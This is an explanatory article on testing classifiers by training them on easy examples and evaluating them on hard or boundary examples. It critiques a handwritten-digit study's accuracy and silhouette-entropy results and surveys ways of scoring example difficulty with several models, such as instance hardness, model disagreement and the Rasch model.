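# Training classifiers on easy examples and testing them on boundary examples

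## What the test is and why ordinary accuracy is not enough

An easy-to-hard test evaluates a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The tester first runs several other models on a collection of examples and records which examples they classify correctly. The tester then trains the classifier only on the easy examples, which all or nearly all of the other models got right, and measures its accuracy on the hard ones, which some or all of them got wrong.

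Melde, Laubenheimer and colleagues (2021), in *An Architecture to Quantify the Risk of AI-Models*, tried this on images of handwritten digits, but they had home care in mind. Companies sell sensor systems that alert nursing staff when a resident living at home seems to be in danger or does something unusual. Before launch, a provider usually has only a modest amount of data for evaluating such a system, much of it from laboratories, so the usual performance measures can't reliably estimate how many false alarms or missed events there will be after launch. Melde and colleagues give "drinking a glass of water" and "brushing your teeth" as an example of two activities that are difficult to tell apart.

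### Two gestures and a boundary

Drinking and brushing teeth both involve picking up an object, lifting it to the mouth and later putting it down. Suppose the resident wears a motion sensor on the wrist. The developers record volunteers drinking and brushing, label each recording with the correct activity, and divide the recordings into a training set and a test set. A procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers largely match the labels in the training set. The developers hold back the test set, and accuracy is the share of it that the classifier gets right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Developers may do whatever they like with the training set, and they rank the resulting classifiers by their accuracy on the test set.

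Suppose each recording is a single number, the number of times per second that the hand reverses direction near the mouth. Drinking gives low values and brushing gives high ones, so a classifier might answer "drinking" below 1 and "brushing" above it. The value 1 is then its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one class to the other. With more measurements, the boundary becomes a line or a surface. Text has no continuous space in which to draw a surface, so *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines the boundary by which inputs fall into which class.

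The margin of an example is its distance from the decision boundary. With the boundary at 1 reversal per second, a recording with 3 reversals per second has a margin of 2, and one with 1.1 has a margin of 0.1. If a recording x consists of several measurements and the classifier answers according to the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, the margin is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Curved boundaries usually have no such formula, but *Input margins can predict generalization too* likewise defines the margin as the shortest distance to the boundary.

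That distance depends on whether it is measured in the raw sensor readings or inside the network. A neural network rarely separates the classes directly in the raw readings. Melde and colleagues assume a network with two parts, an embedder that turns each input into a short list of numbers (a vector) and a classifier head that turns the vector into a class. In a well-trained network, the drinking recordings should form one cluster in the space of these vectors, called the latent space, and the brushing recordings another. Recordings with similar raw readings can end up far apart in the latent space, and dissimilar ones close together, so an example may be near the boundary in one space but not in the other.

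A boundary example lies close to the border between two classes, such as a recording of a resident who brushes their teeth very slowly, or who rinses from a glass with the toothbrush still in hand. A classifier's decision boundary may differ from the border between the activities. Training constrains the decision boundary only through the available recordings, and if those are all clear cases, many different boundaries fit them.

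### What a similar test set leaves out

Developers commonly draw the training and test sets from the same source. *Robustness quantification* (2025) notes that people often tacitly assume both sets follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example is as common in one set as in the other. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. The assumption is harmless when the system will meet the same mixture of examples in use, but it causes trouble when the system meets cases that neither set contained.

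Suppose every recorded drink in the training and test sets has fewer than 0.5 reversals per second, and every recorded brushing has more than 3. A classifier with its boundary at 1 and another with its boundary at 2.5 would both score 100%. If a resident with stiff hands then brushes at 2 reversals per second, the first classifier reports brushing and the second reports drinking. The provider could not have foreseen this error from the test scores. Melde and colleagues' central argument is that when in-between situations are rare in both sets, the quality assessment hardly covers them, although the model's behaviour in those situations determines the risk of using it.

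*Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* tested networks on artificial images that pass gradually from one handwritten digit to another. Networks with equal accuracy on the standard test set behaved differently on these images.

A few in-between cases in the test set do not help much, because accuracy is an average. If a share p of the test set consists of in-between cases, then

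overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on clear cases + p × accuracy on in-between cases.

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of clear recordings and 50% of in-between ones. On a test set where one recording in a hundred is in-between, its overall accuracy is 98.5%. In a home where one recording in five is in-between, its accuracy is 89.2%. Improving it from 50% to 90% on in-between recordings would raise its test set accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily take for noise.

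Boundary examples may make up even less than one in a hundred of the test images. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) searched the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and found only 12 to which a classifier gave a confidence of 40% to 60% for each of two digits. A model could get all 12 wrong and lose only 0.12 percentage points of accuracy. The count is a rough guide, since it depends on the classifier and on how ambiguity is defined.

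Averaging can also hide differences between models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes five language models, each fine-tuned on one of five difficulty levels of a set of mathematics problems. Their average scores made them look equally capable, and the differences appeared only when each level was scored separately.

Activity recognition, the home-care system's field, has several examples of test data without awkward cases. Wang, Allman-Farinelli and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Sensor-Based Capture of Eating and Drinking Occasions*, examined 52 devices and found that 31 had been tested on a limited range of foods or behaviours. One of the devices is a chest-worn badge that detects drinking, and the reviewers note that its test did not include similar activities, such as brushing teeth.

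Researchers sometimes remove in-between cases on purpose. Nikookar, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source, Open Data Approach to Activity Classification from Triaxial Accelerometry*, recorded 23 healthy volunteers lying, sitting, standing, walking and jogging, and cut the recordings into windows of a few seconds. They excluded windows with a clear transition between two activities from both training and testing. They acknowledge that this can inflate the results relative to continuous monitoring, where transitions are common, and they describe their model as "rather unstable" on transitional data. They do not measure the size of the inflation. They have a fair defence for the exclusion, since a model cannot correctly assign a movement to one of five classes if it belongs to none of them, though other in-between cases do have a right answer that the classifier misses.

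A test score can be flattering because in-between cases are missing, but also because the classifier is tested on the same people it learned from. Moschetti, Fiorini and colleagues (2016), in *Recognition of Daily Gestures with Wearable Inertial Rings and Bracelets*, chose nine similar gestures, including drinking from a glass and brushing teeth, because earlier studies had mostly used sets of gestures that were easy to tell apart. With a wrist sensor alone, one of their classifiers reached 98% accuracy when it had learned from the same person's gestures and 65% when it had learned only from other people's. The gestures were equally clear in both cases, since the volunteers performed each one separately and the researchers marked where it began and ended.

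How the data are split can also make accuracy misleading. Many studies cut a continuous recording into overlapping windows and assign them at random to the training and test sets, so the test set contains stretches of signal that also occur in the training set. Experiments in *Too Good To Be True* (2023) showed that this greatly overstates accuracy. An easy-to-hard test addresses only the shortage of difficult cases in the evaluation, so it fixes neither problem.

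### Score, split, train and test

The procedure has three steps.

1. **Score the examples.** Several sorting models classify every example, and each example receives a difficulty score. In the simplest version this is the number of models that get it wrong, so that with seven models it runs from 0 to 7.
2. **Split them.** The tester chooses a threshold. Examples below it are easy and the others are hard. A strict threshold counts an example as hard as soon as a single sorting model fails on it.
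3. **Train on easy, test on hard.** A new model learns from easy examples only, and the tester measures its accuracy on the hard ones.

In the home-care case, several different networks would classify every recording of drinking and brushing. The recordings they all got right would form the easy set. The slow brushing and the rinsing would probably end up in the hard set, and so would an ordinary drink that someone had mislabelled "brushing".

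This last possibility matters because the sorting records model failures, which have many causes besides closeness to the border between two classes. Geissler, Nshimyimana and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Confusion*, in effect carried out the first step on six collections of activity recordings. They trained six kinds of model and looked for windows that none of them classified correctly. The share ranged from 0.44% to 12.06%, depending on the collection and the set of labels. Some of these windows contained transitions between activities. In others, the labels were ambiguous or a volunteer who was supposed to be still had moved. Similarly, *Bayes-TrEx* has 84 digit images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, compared with 12 ambiguous ones. Boundary examples are therefore only one kind of hard example.

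The procedure is not specific to sensors or images. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models. They used the recorded answers of thousands of models to compute a difficulty score for each question in six datasets, then sorted each dataset by difficulty into ten groups of equal size. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

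### The four results a full test needs

A low score on hard examples means little by itself. A full test compares a model trained on both easy and hard examples with one trained only on easy examples, scoring each on easy and hard examples that neither was trained on. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Accuracy on easy test examples | Accuracy on hard test examples |
|---|---|---|
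| Trained on easy and hard examples | 99% | 80% |
| Trained on easy examples only | 98% | 60% |

The model trained only on easy examples falls from 98% accuracy on easy test examples to 60% on hard ones. The gap in its training does not explain the whole 38-point drop, because the model trained on all the examples also falls, from 99% to 80%. That 19-point drop reflects how much harder the hard test examples are, even for a model that has learned from others like them. They are harder partly because the sorting fills the hard set with examples that models have already failed on.

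To isolate the effect of training, one has to change only the training data and keep the test examples the same. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, explains why with the task of finding wheat heads in photographs. A model trained on European fields does worse on North American ones. If North American wheat grows more densely, its heads are harder for any model to find, even one trained on North American fields, so comparing the first model's performance on the two continents overstates the damage done by the shift. It is better to compare a model trained on European fields with one trained on North American fields, using the same North American photographs to test both.

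In the table, leaving hard examples out of training lowers accuracy on the hard test examples by 20 points, from 80% to 60%, and on the easy ones by 1 point, from 99% to 98%. The difference between these two losses, 19 points, is the loss specific to hard examples. Accuracy falls by 38 points between easy and hard test examples for the model trained without hard examples, and by 19 points for the fully trained model, which gives the same difference.

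Removing the hard examples also makes the training set smaller, and a model may do worse simply because it had less data to learn from. A size-matched control accounts for this by training a model on a random sample with as many examples as the easy set. This model can replace the fully trained model in the comparison or be added as a third row. Similarly, when *WILDS* adds examples from the test conditions to the training set, it typically removes others to keep the size about the same.

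Published studies do not always report every cell of the table. Melde and colleagues report test accuracy only for models trained on easy digits and tested on hard ones, the cell with 60% in the invented example. They nevertheless treat performance in that setting as a measure of how well a model extrapolates, and thereby of how robust it is. Extrapolation, robustness and the broader term generalisation each have several meanings, so the definitions here are provisional. Generalisation is the correct classification of examples that were not in the training set, as when a network that has learned from some handwritten threes recognises others, an illustration from the Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable*. Extrapolation is the correct classification of examples outside the range that the training set covered, here hard examples after training on easy ones. Robustness is a classifier's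 ability to stay accurate when its inputs are less favourable than those it learned from.

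## The handwritten-digit experiment in detail

Melde and colleagues, from the Karlsruhe University of Applied Sciences and the company Inferics, published their study in December 2021. They tried the method on MNIST and left activity recordings for later work. MNIST contains 70,000 labelled images of single digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with a standard split of 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

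### Sorting the test images

Melde and colleagues sorted the test images into easy and hard using seven convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to pick up local patterns such as strokes and corners, and combine the results over several layers. They took the designs from well-known publications and blog posts, and chose ones that differed in the number, size and order of their layers. They trained all seven on the same 60,000 images, ran them on the 10,000 test images, and counted how many networks got each test image wrong. An image went into the hard set (they call it "difficult") if at least one network got it wrong, which gave 9,632 easy images and 368 hard ones.

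The paper also describes the sorting in two ways that do not match this rule. It refers to majority voting, but a majority of seven is four, and a single error was enough to count an image as hard. It also says the hard images lie close to the decision boundary in the network's latent space, although the sorting does not measure distance.

Some of the hard images look like boundary cases. The paper shows a four that one network classified as a four and another as a nine, and a seven that was classified once as a seven and once as a nine. Nines are over-represented in the hard set as a whole.

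### Accuracy after training on easy images only

In the second step, Melde and colleagues trained three of the seven designs from scratch on easy images only and tested them on the hard ones. CNN1 is a small network with two convolutional layers, and CNN2 is a deeper one. VGG8 is a shortened version of VGG16, a widely used image network that cannot process images as small as MNIST's. The researchers report accuracy after 7 and 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

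| Network | Hard images, 7 epochs | Hard images, 100 epochs | Training images, 7 epochs | Training images, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 56.7% | 78.2% | 99.69% | 99.96% |
| CNN2 | 37.2% | 84.7% | 99.48% | 99.97% |
| VGG8 | 45.4% | 78.4% | 97.94% | 99.98% |

Accuracy on the easy training images was a poor predictor of accuracy on the hard ones. After 7 epochs, CNN2 classified 99.5% of the training images correctly but misclassified nearly two thirds of the hard images. Over the next 93 epochs, its training accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, while its accuracy on hard images more than doubled, moving it from the worst of the three networks to the best. Taken at face value, the table shows that a network can keep improving its decision boundary long after it has learned nearly all the easy images.

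The reported accuracies, however, do not all fit a test on 368 images. The paper gives CNN2's accuracy after 7 epochs as 0.37174, but 136 correct answers out of 368 would give 0.36957, and 137 would give 0.37228. The printed figure matches 171 correct answers out of 460. All six of the 7-epoch figures, for training and hard images alike, fit a split into 9,540 easy and 460 hard images. All six of the 100-epoch figures fit a split into 9,083 easy and 917 hard images. Both splits add up to 10,000, the size of the test set, so the networks apparently learned from the easy part of the test set and never saw the 60,000 training images. The paper mentions neither split. Perhaps the sorting was repeated between experiments.

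If the two columns do use different hard sets, longer training may not explain all of the improvement. Suppose the 917 images include the earlier 460. The earlier sorting had then classed the other 457 as easy, and a network might well get most of them right. In the extreme case where CNN1 got all 457 right, it would have classified 260 of the original 460 correctly after 100 epochs, one fewer than after 7, so its whole improvement could come from the change of test images. On the same assumptions, accuracy on the original 460 would have risen from 45% to 57% for VGG8 and from 37% to 70% for CNN2. If the hard sets do overlap in this way, CNN2's gain is too large for the change of test images to explain alone.

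### Silhouette values

Accuracy measures only whether answers are right. Melde and colleagues also wanted to know how cleanly a network separates the ten digits, so they looked at the latent space of VGG8. They removed its output layer, so that the last remaining layer gives three numbers for each image. Those numbers are the image's coordinates in three-dimensional space, where the ten digits should form ten clusters.

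To measure how well each point sits in its cluster, they used a statistic from Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*. For a point x, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster. Then take each other cluster in turn, average the distances from x to all of its points, and let b be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette value is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that x is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. Near 0, x is about equally far from two clusters, and near −1 it lies much closer to some other cluster than to its own.

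In one of Rousseeuw's examples, a class of political science students rated how different twelve countries were from one another. A clustering algorithm divided the countries into two groups and put India with China, Cuba, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. India's silhouette value was −0.04, so India fitted neither group well. Moving it to the other group would have changed the value to +0.04.

In that example, an algorithm formed the clusters. Melde and colleagues instead treat each digit as a cluster, so they compare a nine with the other nines wherever the network has put them. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025), which studies a method for drawing high-dimensional data in a few dimensions, uses silhouettes the same way and treats a value near 0 as a sign of a boundary point.

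Melde and colleagues measure distance by direction. The cosine distance between two vectors x and y is

d(x, y) = 1 − (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and a distance of 0.4 to about 53 degrees.

A clearly written nine might have an average distance of 0.1 to the other nines and 0.4 to the fours, the nearest other digit. Its silhouette value is then (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75. A nine with a gap at the top of its loop might have an average distance of 0.30 to the other nines and 0.32 to the fours, which gives a value of (0.32 − 0.30) / 0.32, or about 0.06. If the clearly written nine's two distances were swapped, so that it lay among the fours, its value would be −0.75.

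A low silhouette value doesn't always mean that an image is near the decision boundary. Rousseeuw intended the measure for compact, clearly separated clusters. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) examines its use for finding groups in networks of connected points and reports that it performs poorly when clusters have irregular shapes. Digits can easily form such clusters, since some people put a bar through their sevens and others don't. Suppose a neural network places the two kinds of seven in separate, equally large clumps. The average distance is 0.05 within a clump, 0.6 between the clumps, and 0.4 from a seven to the nearest other digit. Then a is about 0.325 and the silhouette value is only 0.19, even though the output layer may recognise both clumps as sevens without difficulty.

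### SoftMax and ArcFace

How tight the clusters become depends partly on the loss function, the formula that calculates a penalty for each answer during training. The training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this penalty. Melde and colleagues compared two loss functions on VGG8.

SoftMax loss is the usual choice for classification. The output layer has a weight vector W and a constant b for each class, and the score of a class is W·x + b, where x is the latent vector of the image. SoftMax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 3 while the other scores 1, the correct class has a probability of 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. With scores of 5 and 1, the penalty is 0.02. Once the correct class is a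 few points ahead, the penalty can't fall much further, so training does little to pull the image closer to others of its class.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced a loss function that keeps up the pressure. They designed it for face recognition, where a system has to tell apart people who weren't in its training data, and where loose clusters are therefore a serious weakness. ArcFace sets the lengths of the latent vector and the weight vectors to 1, so that a score depends only on the angle θ between them, and multiplies the cosine of this angle by a constant s (unrelated to the silhouette value). For the correct class only, it adds a fixed margin m to the angle before taking the cosine. With θ_c for the angle to the correct class, the penalty is

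−log [ e^(s·cos(θ_c + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_c + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where the sum runs over all the other classes j.

Deng and colleagues used s = 64 and m = 0.5 radians, which is about 29 degrees. Suppose an image lies 40 degrees from the weight vector of its own class and 60 degrees from that of the only other class. It is on the correct side of the boundary, and with no margin its penalty would be almost zero. The loss function adds the margin to the first angle, making it 69 degrees, which raises the penalty to about 8.7. Training continues to move the image toward its own class until it is closer to that class than to the other by more than the margin.

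In a small demonstration, Deng and colleagues trained networks with a two-dimensional latent space on photographs of eight people, about 1,500 of each person. SoftMax roughly separated the people but left the borders between them blurred, while ArcFace left visible gaps between them.

This matters for the comparison in the digit study because ArcFace optimises angles, and a silhouette value based on cosine distance also measures angles. A network trained with SoftMax can also separate classes by the length of the latent vector, which cosine distance ignores. ArcFace would therefore probably do well on this measure even if it classified no more images correctly than SoftMax.

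### The entropy of the silhouette histogram

Each combination of training set, test set and loss function gives one silhouette value per test image. Melde and colleagues plot these values as a histogram with 500 bins. If the bins cover the whole range from −1 to 1, each is 0.004 wide. To reduce the histogram to a single number they calculate its entropy,

S = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of images in bin i. The formula in the paper has no minus sign. Without it the result could never be above zero, and all the entropies in the paper are positive, so this is evidently a misprint.

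If all the images fall into one bin, p = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If they spread evenly over 16 bins, each p is 1/16, its logarithm is −4, and the entropy is 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4 bits. In general, an even spread over 2^S bins has an entropy of S bits. Melde and colleagues expect a network that separates the digits well to produce a narrow peak at the right-hand end of the histogram, and so a low entropy, while poor separation scatters the images and gives a high entropy.

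| Trained on | Tested on | SoftMax, 7 epochs | SoftMax, 100 | SoftMax, 200 | ArcFace, 7 epochs | ArcFace, 100 | ArcFace, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training set | Easy images | 2.09 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 2.13 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Original training set | All test images | 2.27 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 2.37 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Original training set | Hard images | 4.89 | 4.45 | 4.21 | 4.91 | 3.24 | 3.38 |
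| Easy images only | Hard images | 5.39 | 4.96 | 5.09 | 5.52 | 4.99 | 4.81 |

The paper concludes that training only on easy images gives less robust models than training on a full set that also contains hard ones. The best evidence for this is the entropy on hard images, which is higher after easy-only training in all six cases, by 0.50 to 0.88 bits with SoftMax and by 0.61 to 1.75 bits with ArcFace. After 200 epochs with ArcFace, for example, the values for hard images are as spread out as an even distribution over 10 bins if the network learned from the original training set, and over 28 bins if it learned only from easy images. Unlike the accuracy table, this comparison changes the training data while keeping the kind of test image the same. However, the two training sets also differ in size, since the original has 60,000 images and the easy set has fewer than 10,000.

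Most of the rise in entropy occurs even when training isn't restricted to easy images. A SoftMax network trained on the original set for 200 epochs has an entropy of 1.57 bits on easy images and 4.21 on hard ones. Training only on easy images raises the entropy on hard images by another 0.88 bits, to 5.09, so three quarters of the total rise occurs without that restriction. With ArcFace the share is about two thirds. The table doesn't include a network trained and tested on easy images, so it can't show whether easy-only training also loosens the clusters of easy digits.

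The results for ArcFace are more mixed than the paper suggests. The paper concludes from plots of the latent space that ArcFace separated the clusters better regardless of the number of epochs. In the table, its entropy is lower than SoftMax's in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all four after 200 epochs. After 7 epochs it is slightly higher in all four, and after 100 epochs of easy-only training the two are practically equal (4.99 and 4.96). The paper gives a single value for each setting, with no repeated runs, so differences of a few hundredths of a bit could be chance. ArcFace's advantage on images of ordinary difficulty is much too large to be chance. After 200 epochs, its entropy on the full test set is 0.40 bits, compared with 1.71 for SoftMax.

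### Spread and position

Entropy depends on how the images are spread across the bins, regardless of which bins they occupy. A histogram has an entropy of 0 bits whether every image is in the last bin before +1 or in the first bin after −1. The authors would call the first case a perfect result, but in the second every image is grouped with the wrong digit.

A whole data set can't have a silhouette value of −1. An image gets a value near −1 only if some other class is packed tightly around it, and the images of the most tightly packed class can't be near −1. A group of hard images could get a value of −1 if the silhouette compares them with clusters of easy images and the network has put all of them in the wrong clusters. The paper doesn't specify whether distances are measured only between the tested images or also to other images.

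A network that can't tell any digit from any other can also get a perfect score. Suppose it maps every image to the same vector. Then a and b are both 0 for every image, and Rousseeuw's definition sets the silhouette value to 0 whenever a and b are equal. All the images therefore fall into one bin, and the entropy is 0 bits.

Entropy can also misrank less extreme histograms. Suppose one network spreads its images evenly over the 16 bins closest to +1, so that every silhouette value is above 0.93 and the entropy is 4 bits. Another network has half its images at +1 and half at −1, for an entropy of 1 bit. The second network is far better by the paper's measure, although half of its images lie with the wrong digit. The average silhouette value, which Rousseeuw used as a summary, ranks the two correctly, at about 0.97 for the first network and 0 for the second.

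Low entropy does seem to have gone together with good separation in this experiment, but a reader can only tell from the histograms. The paper describes the low-entropy histograms as having their peak on the right, where it should be. If someone applied the measure to new data and reported only the entropy, a low value could mean either very good or very bad separation. Reporting the average silhouette value as well would remove most of the doubt.

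The experiment doesn't establish whether good separation also means robustness. The paper describes the entropy as "proven" to be useful for determining a model's robustness, but doesn't compare it with any independent measure of robustness. The closest available check is VGG8 trained only on easy images. Between 7 and 100 epochs, its accuracy on hard images rose by 33 percentage points, while its SoftMax entropy fell by only 0.43 bits, from 5.39 to 4.96. This comparison assumes that the accuracy table refers to SoftMax and that the hard images were comparable. The paper reports no accuracies for ArcFace, so its claim that better clustering makes ArcFace models more robust is based only on the clustering.

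### The missing baseline

The accuracy table omits the same three networks' accuracy on the hard images after training on the original training set. This omission matters more than the choice of summary statistic, because without that baseline readers can't tell how much training only on easy images lowered the networks' accuracy.

Results from other MNIST networks give a rough idea of the missing baseline. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, An, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained 30 copies each of several simple convolutional designs on the 60,000 training images. Each design's average test accuracy was between 99.53% and 99.69%, or 31 to 47 errors in 10,000 images. Even if all 47 errors fell among the 368 hard images, the network would get 321 right, or 87%. On a hard set of 917 images, the size that fits the 100-epoch figures, it would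 get at least 870 right, or about 95%. Compared with that baseline, training only on easy images lowered accuracy on hard images by at least 16 percentage points for VGG8 and CNN1 and at least 10 for CNN2.

The networks in the digit study were probably weaker than this. Each of the 368 hard images was missed by at least one of the seven sorting networks, so together they made at least 368 errors, an average of about 53 each. An and colleagues also shifted and rotated their training images at random, which raised accuracy slightly. If the baseline was weaker, training only on easy images would have reduced accuracy by less, and nothing in the paper rules out a much smaller reduction.

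Melde and colleagues already had part of a baseline, because they had recorded every answer that the seven fully trained networks gave on the hard images. Those answers alone would make an unfair baseline, since the researchers had picked only images that at least one of the seven networks missed. The networks' average accuracy on the hard set therefore can't be above six in seven, or 86%. A better baseline would come from training new copies of CNN1, CNN2 and VGG8 on the original training set, from different random starting weights, and testing them on the same hard images.

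## Scoring difficulty with several models

The difficulty score Melde and colleagues used, an error count across seven networks, depends on which networks they chose and on randomness in training, and it ignores each network's confidence. Other researchers have combined the answers of several models in ways that keep more of this information. A few have also measured how much the scores change when the models are replaced or retrained.

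### The share of models that err

Divided by seven, the count becomes the share of models that misclassify an example. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014), in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, call this instance hardness. For an example x with the label y and a pool of n models,

IH(x, y) = 1 − (1/n) Σ p_j(y | x)

where p_j(y | x) is 1 if model j gives the example its correct label and 0 if it doesn't. An image that two of seven networks miss has an instance hardness of 2/7, or 0.29.

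A model may classify an example correctly only because it trained on that example, so Smith and colleagues score each example with models that never trained on it. They divide a dataset into ten parts, train on nine, classify the tenth, and repeat until they have classified every part. They do this five times, with different divisions, for each of nine learning algorithms, which gives 45 predictions per example. Melde and colleagues avoided the same problem by scoring only test images.

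The score also depends on which algorithms are in the pool. If every possible algorithm counted equally, including useless ones, all examples would receive the same score. Smith and colleagues therefore considered only algorithms that practitioners commonly use with success. They took 20 of these, grouped the ones that usually gave the same answers, and kept one from each group. The remaining nine included a decision tree, a small neural network and a method that looks up the five most similar training examples.

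In 64 datasets with over 190,000 examples, at least half of the nine algorithms misclassified 17.5% of the examples, and all nine misclassified 2.3%. All nine classified 38.3% correctly. The digit study's rule, which counts an example as hard if any model misclassifies it, would put the other 61.7% in the hard set, compared with 3.7% of the MNIST test images. Most of these datasets are harder than MNIST, but the number of models also matters, because adding models under this rule can only shrink the easy set. If models err independently, an image that a typical model misclassifies one time in ten has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of being classified correctly by all of seven models, and a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) with twenty.

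Counting errors also produces many ties. In the digit study, 96% of the images share the value 0. Smith and colleagues also calculated a graded version, in which p_j is model j's score for the correct label, between 0 and 1. A correct answer with a score of 0.55 then counts for much less than one with a score of 0.99.

### Confidence and disagreement

Instance hardness requires a correct label for every example. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, use two scores that don't, alongside others based on distance to the decision boundary and on retraining. Both start from the probabilities that a network gives to the classes. The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the first score is the average confidence of N models:

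mean confidence = (1/N) Σ max f_i(x)

where f_i(x) is the list of class probabilities from model i. A low value marks a hard example. The second score measures how much the models' probabilities differ from one another:

disagreement = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j JS(f_i(x), f_j(x))

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two probability distributions. To calculate it for distributions p and q, one takes their average m and subtracts the mean entropy of p and q from the entropy of m:

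JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two networks' predicted distributions is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. In bits, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. Suppose the only classes are four and nine, and one network gives "nine" a probability of 99% while the other gives it 1%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each network's distribution has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the divergence is 0.92 bits. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the average is still 50%, but each distribution has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the divergence is 0.03 bits. The networks give opposite answers in both cases, but the divergence is larger in the first because each gives its answer a probability of 99% rather than 60%.

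The following table uses invented figures for four networks and four images, all labelled "nine".

| Image | Probability of "nine" from the four networks | Instance hardness | Disagreement (bits) | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear nine | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Nine with an open loop | 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Steeply slanted nine | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
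| Four mislabelled "nine" | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 |

Each score ranks a different image as the hardest. For instance hardness, it is the mislabelled four, because every network correctly classifies it as a four, which doesn't match its label. For disagreement, it is the slanted nine, because one network confidently predicts a different class from the rest. The mislabelled four has the same disagreement score as the clear nine. For mean confidence, it is the open nine, and the other three images score the same.

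Real scores rarely differ this much. Carlini and colleagues compared five scores on four image collections and found that mean confidence and disagreement were the most strongly correlated pair. They also found that networks trained on MNIST gave most images, even mislabelled ones, a probability of at least 0.999, so mean confidence does little to rank them.

Albiero, Mehta and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*. They average the probabilities from several networks, take the entropy of the average, and repeat this for each epoch of training to smooth out noise. The entropy of the average equals the networks' average entropy plus a measure of their disagreement, so this "confusion score" is high if the networks are individually unsure or if they disagree. In the table it would be 1 bit for the open nine, 0.82 for the slanted nine and 0.08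 for each of the other two. The mislabelled four still counts as easy, as it would under any score that ignores labels.

### The Rasch model

Instance hardness can mislead when different models have classified different examples, since an example will look easy if only strong models have seen it. Exam boards face the same difficulty with pupils who sit different papers. One solution is a statistical model named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which places the ability θ of each test-taker and the difficulty β of each question on a common scale. The probability of a correct answer is

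P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. A classifier with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of getting an example of difficulty 0 right, and a 12% chance with an example of difficulty 3.

Suppose classifiers with an ability of 3 are tested on one image and classifiers with an ability of 0 on another, and half of each group gets its image right. Both images have an instance hardness of 0.5, but the Rasch model gives them difficulties of 3 and 0. It therefore predicts that a new classifier with an ability of 1 is about six times as likely to get the second image right as the first.

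If every model has classified every example, as in the digit study, the Rasch model sorts examples in the same order as instance hardness, because the number of correct answers contains all the information it can use about an example's difficulty. The Rasch difficulties are still useful for predicting how a model of known ability will do. Kordi and colleagues use scores of this kind for questions put to language models.

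The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability for every example, and that a very weak test-taker has almost no chance. Classifiers may violate both assumptions. For instance, a classifier that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. The estimated difficulty of an example also falls without limit if every classifier gets it right, because a lower value always fits the data slightly better, and rises without limit if every classifier gets it wrong. The usual remedies are to drop such examples or to assume in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely.

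### Trivial and impossible images

Models often all classify an image correctly or all misclassify it. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran 11 very different models on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The models included a heavily compressed network, a vision transformer (which uses no convolutional layers), a network that had learned its features without labels, and OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. All 11 models classified 46.0% of the images correctly (the "trivial" images), and all 11 misclassified 11.5% (the "impossible" images). One passage in the paper gives these percentages for images on which all models but one agreed, but the abstract and the figure count only unanimous results.

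The models differed only on the remaining 42.5% of the images. The researchers found a similar split with 13 networks based on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training images, the optimiser and other settings, usually one at a time, and in one case used a different architecture. For these networks, 48.2% of the images were trivial, 14.3% were impossible and 37.5% were in between.

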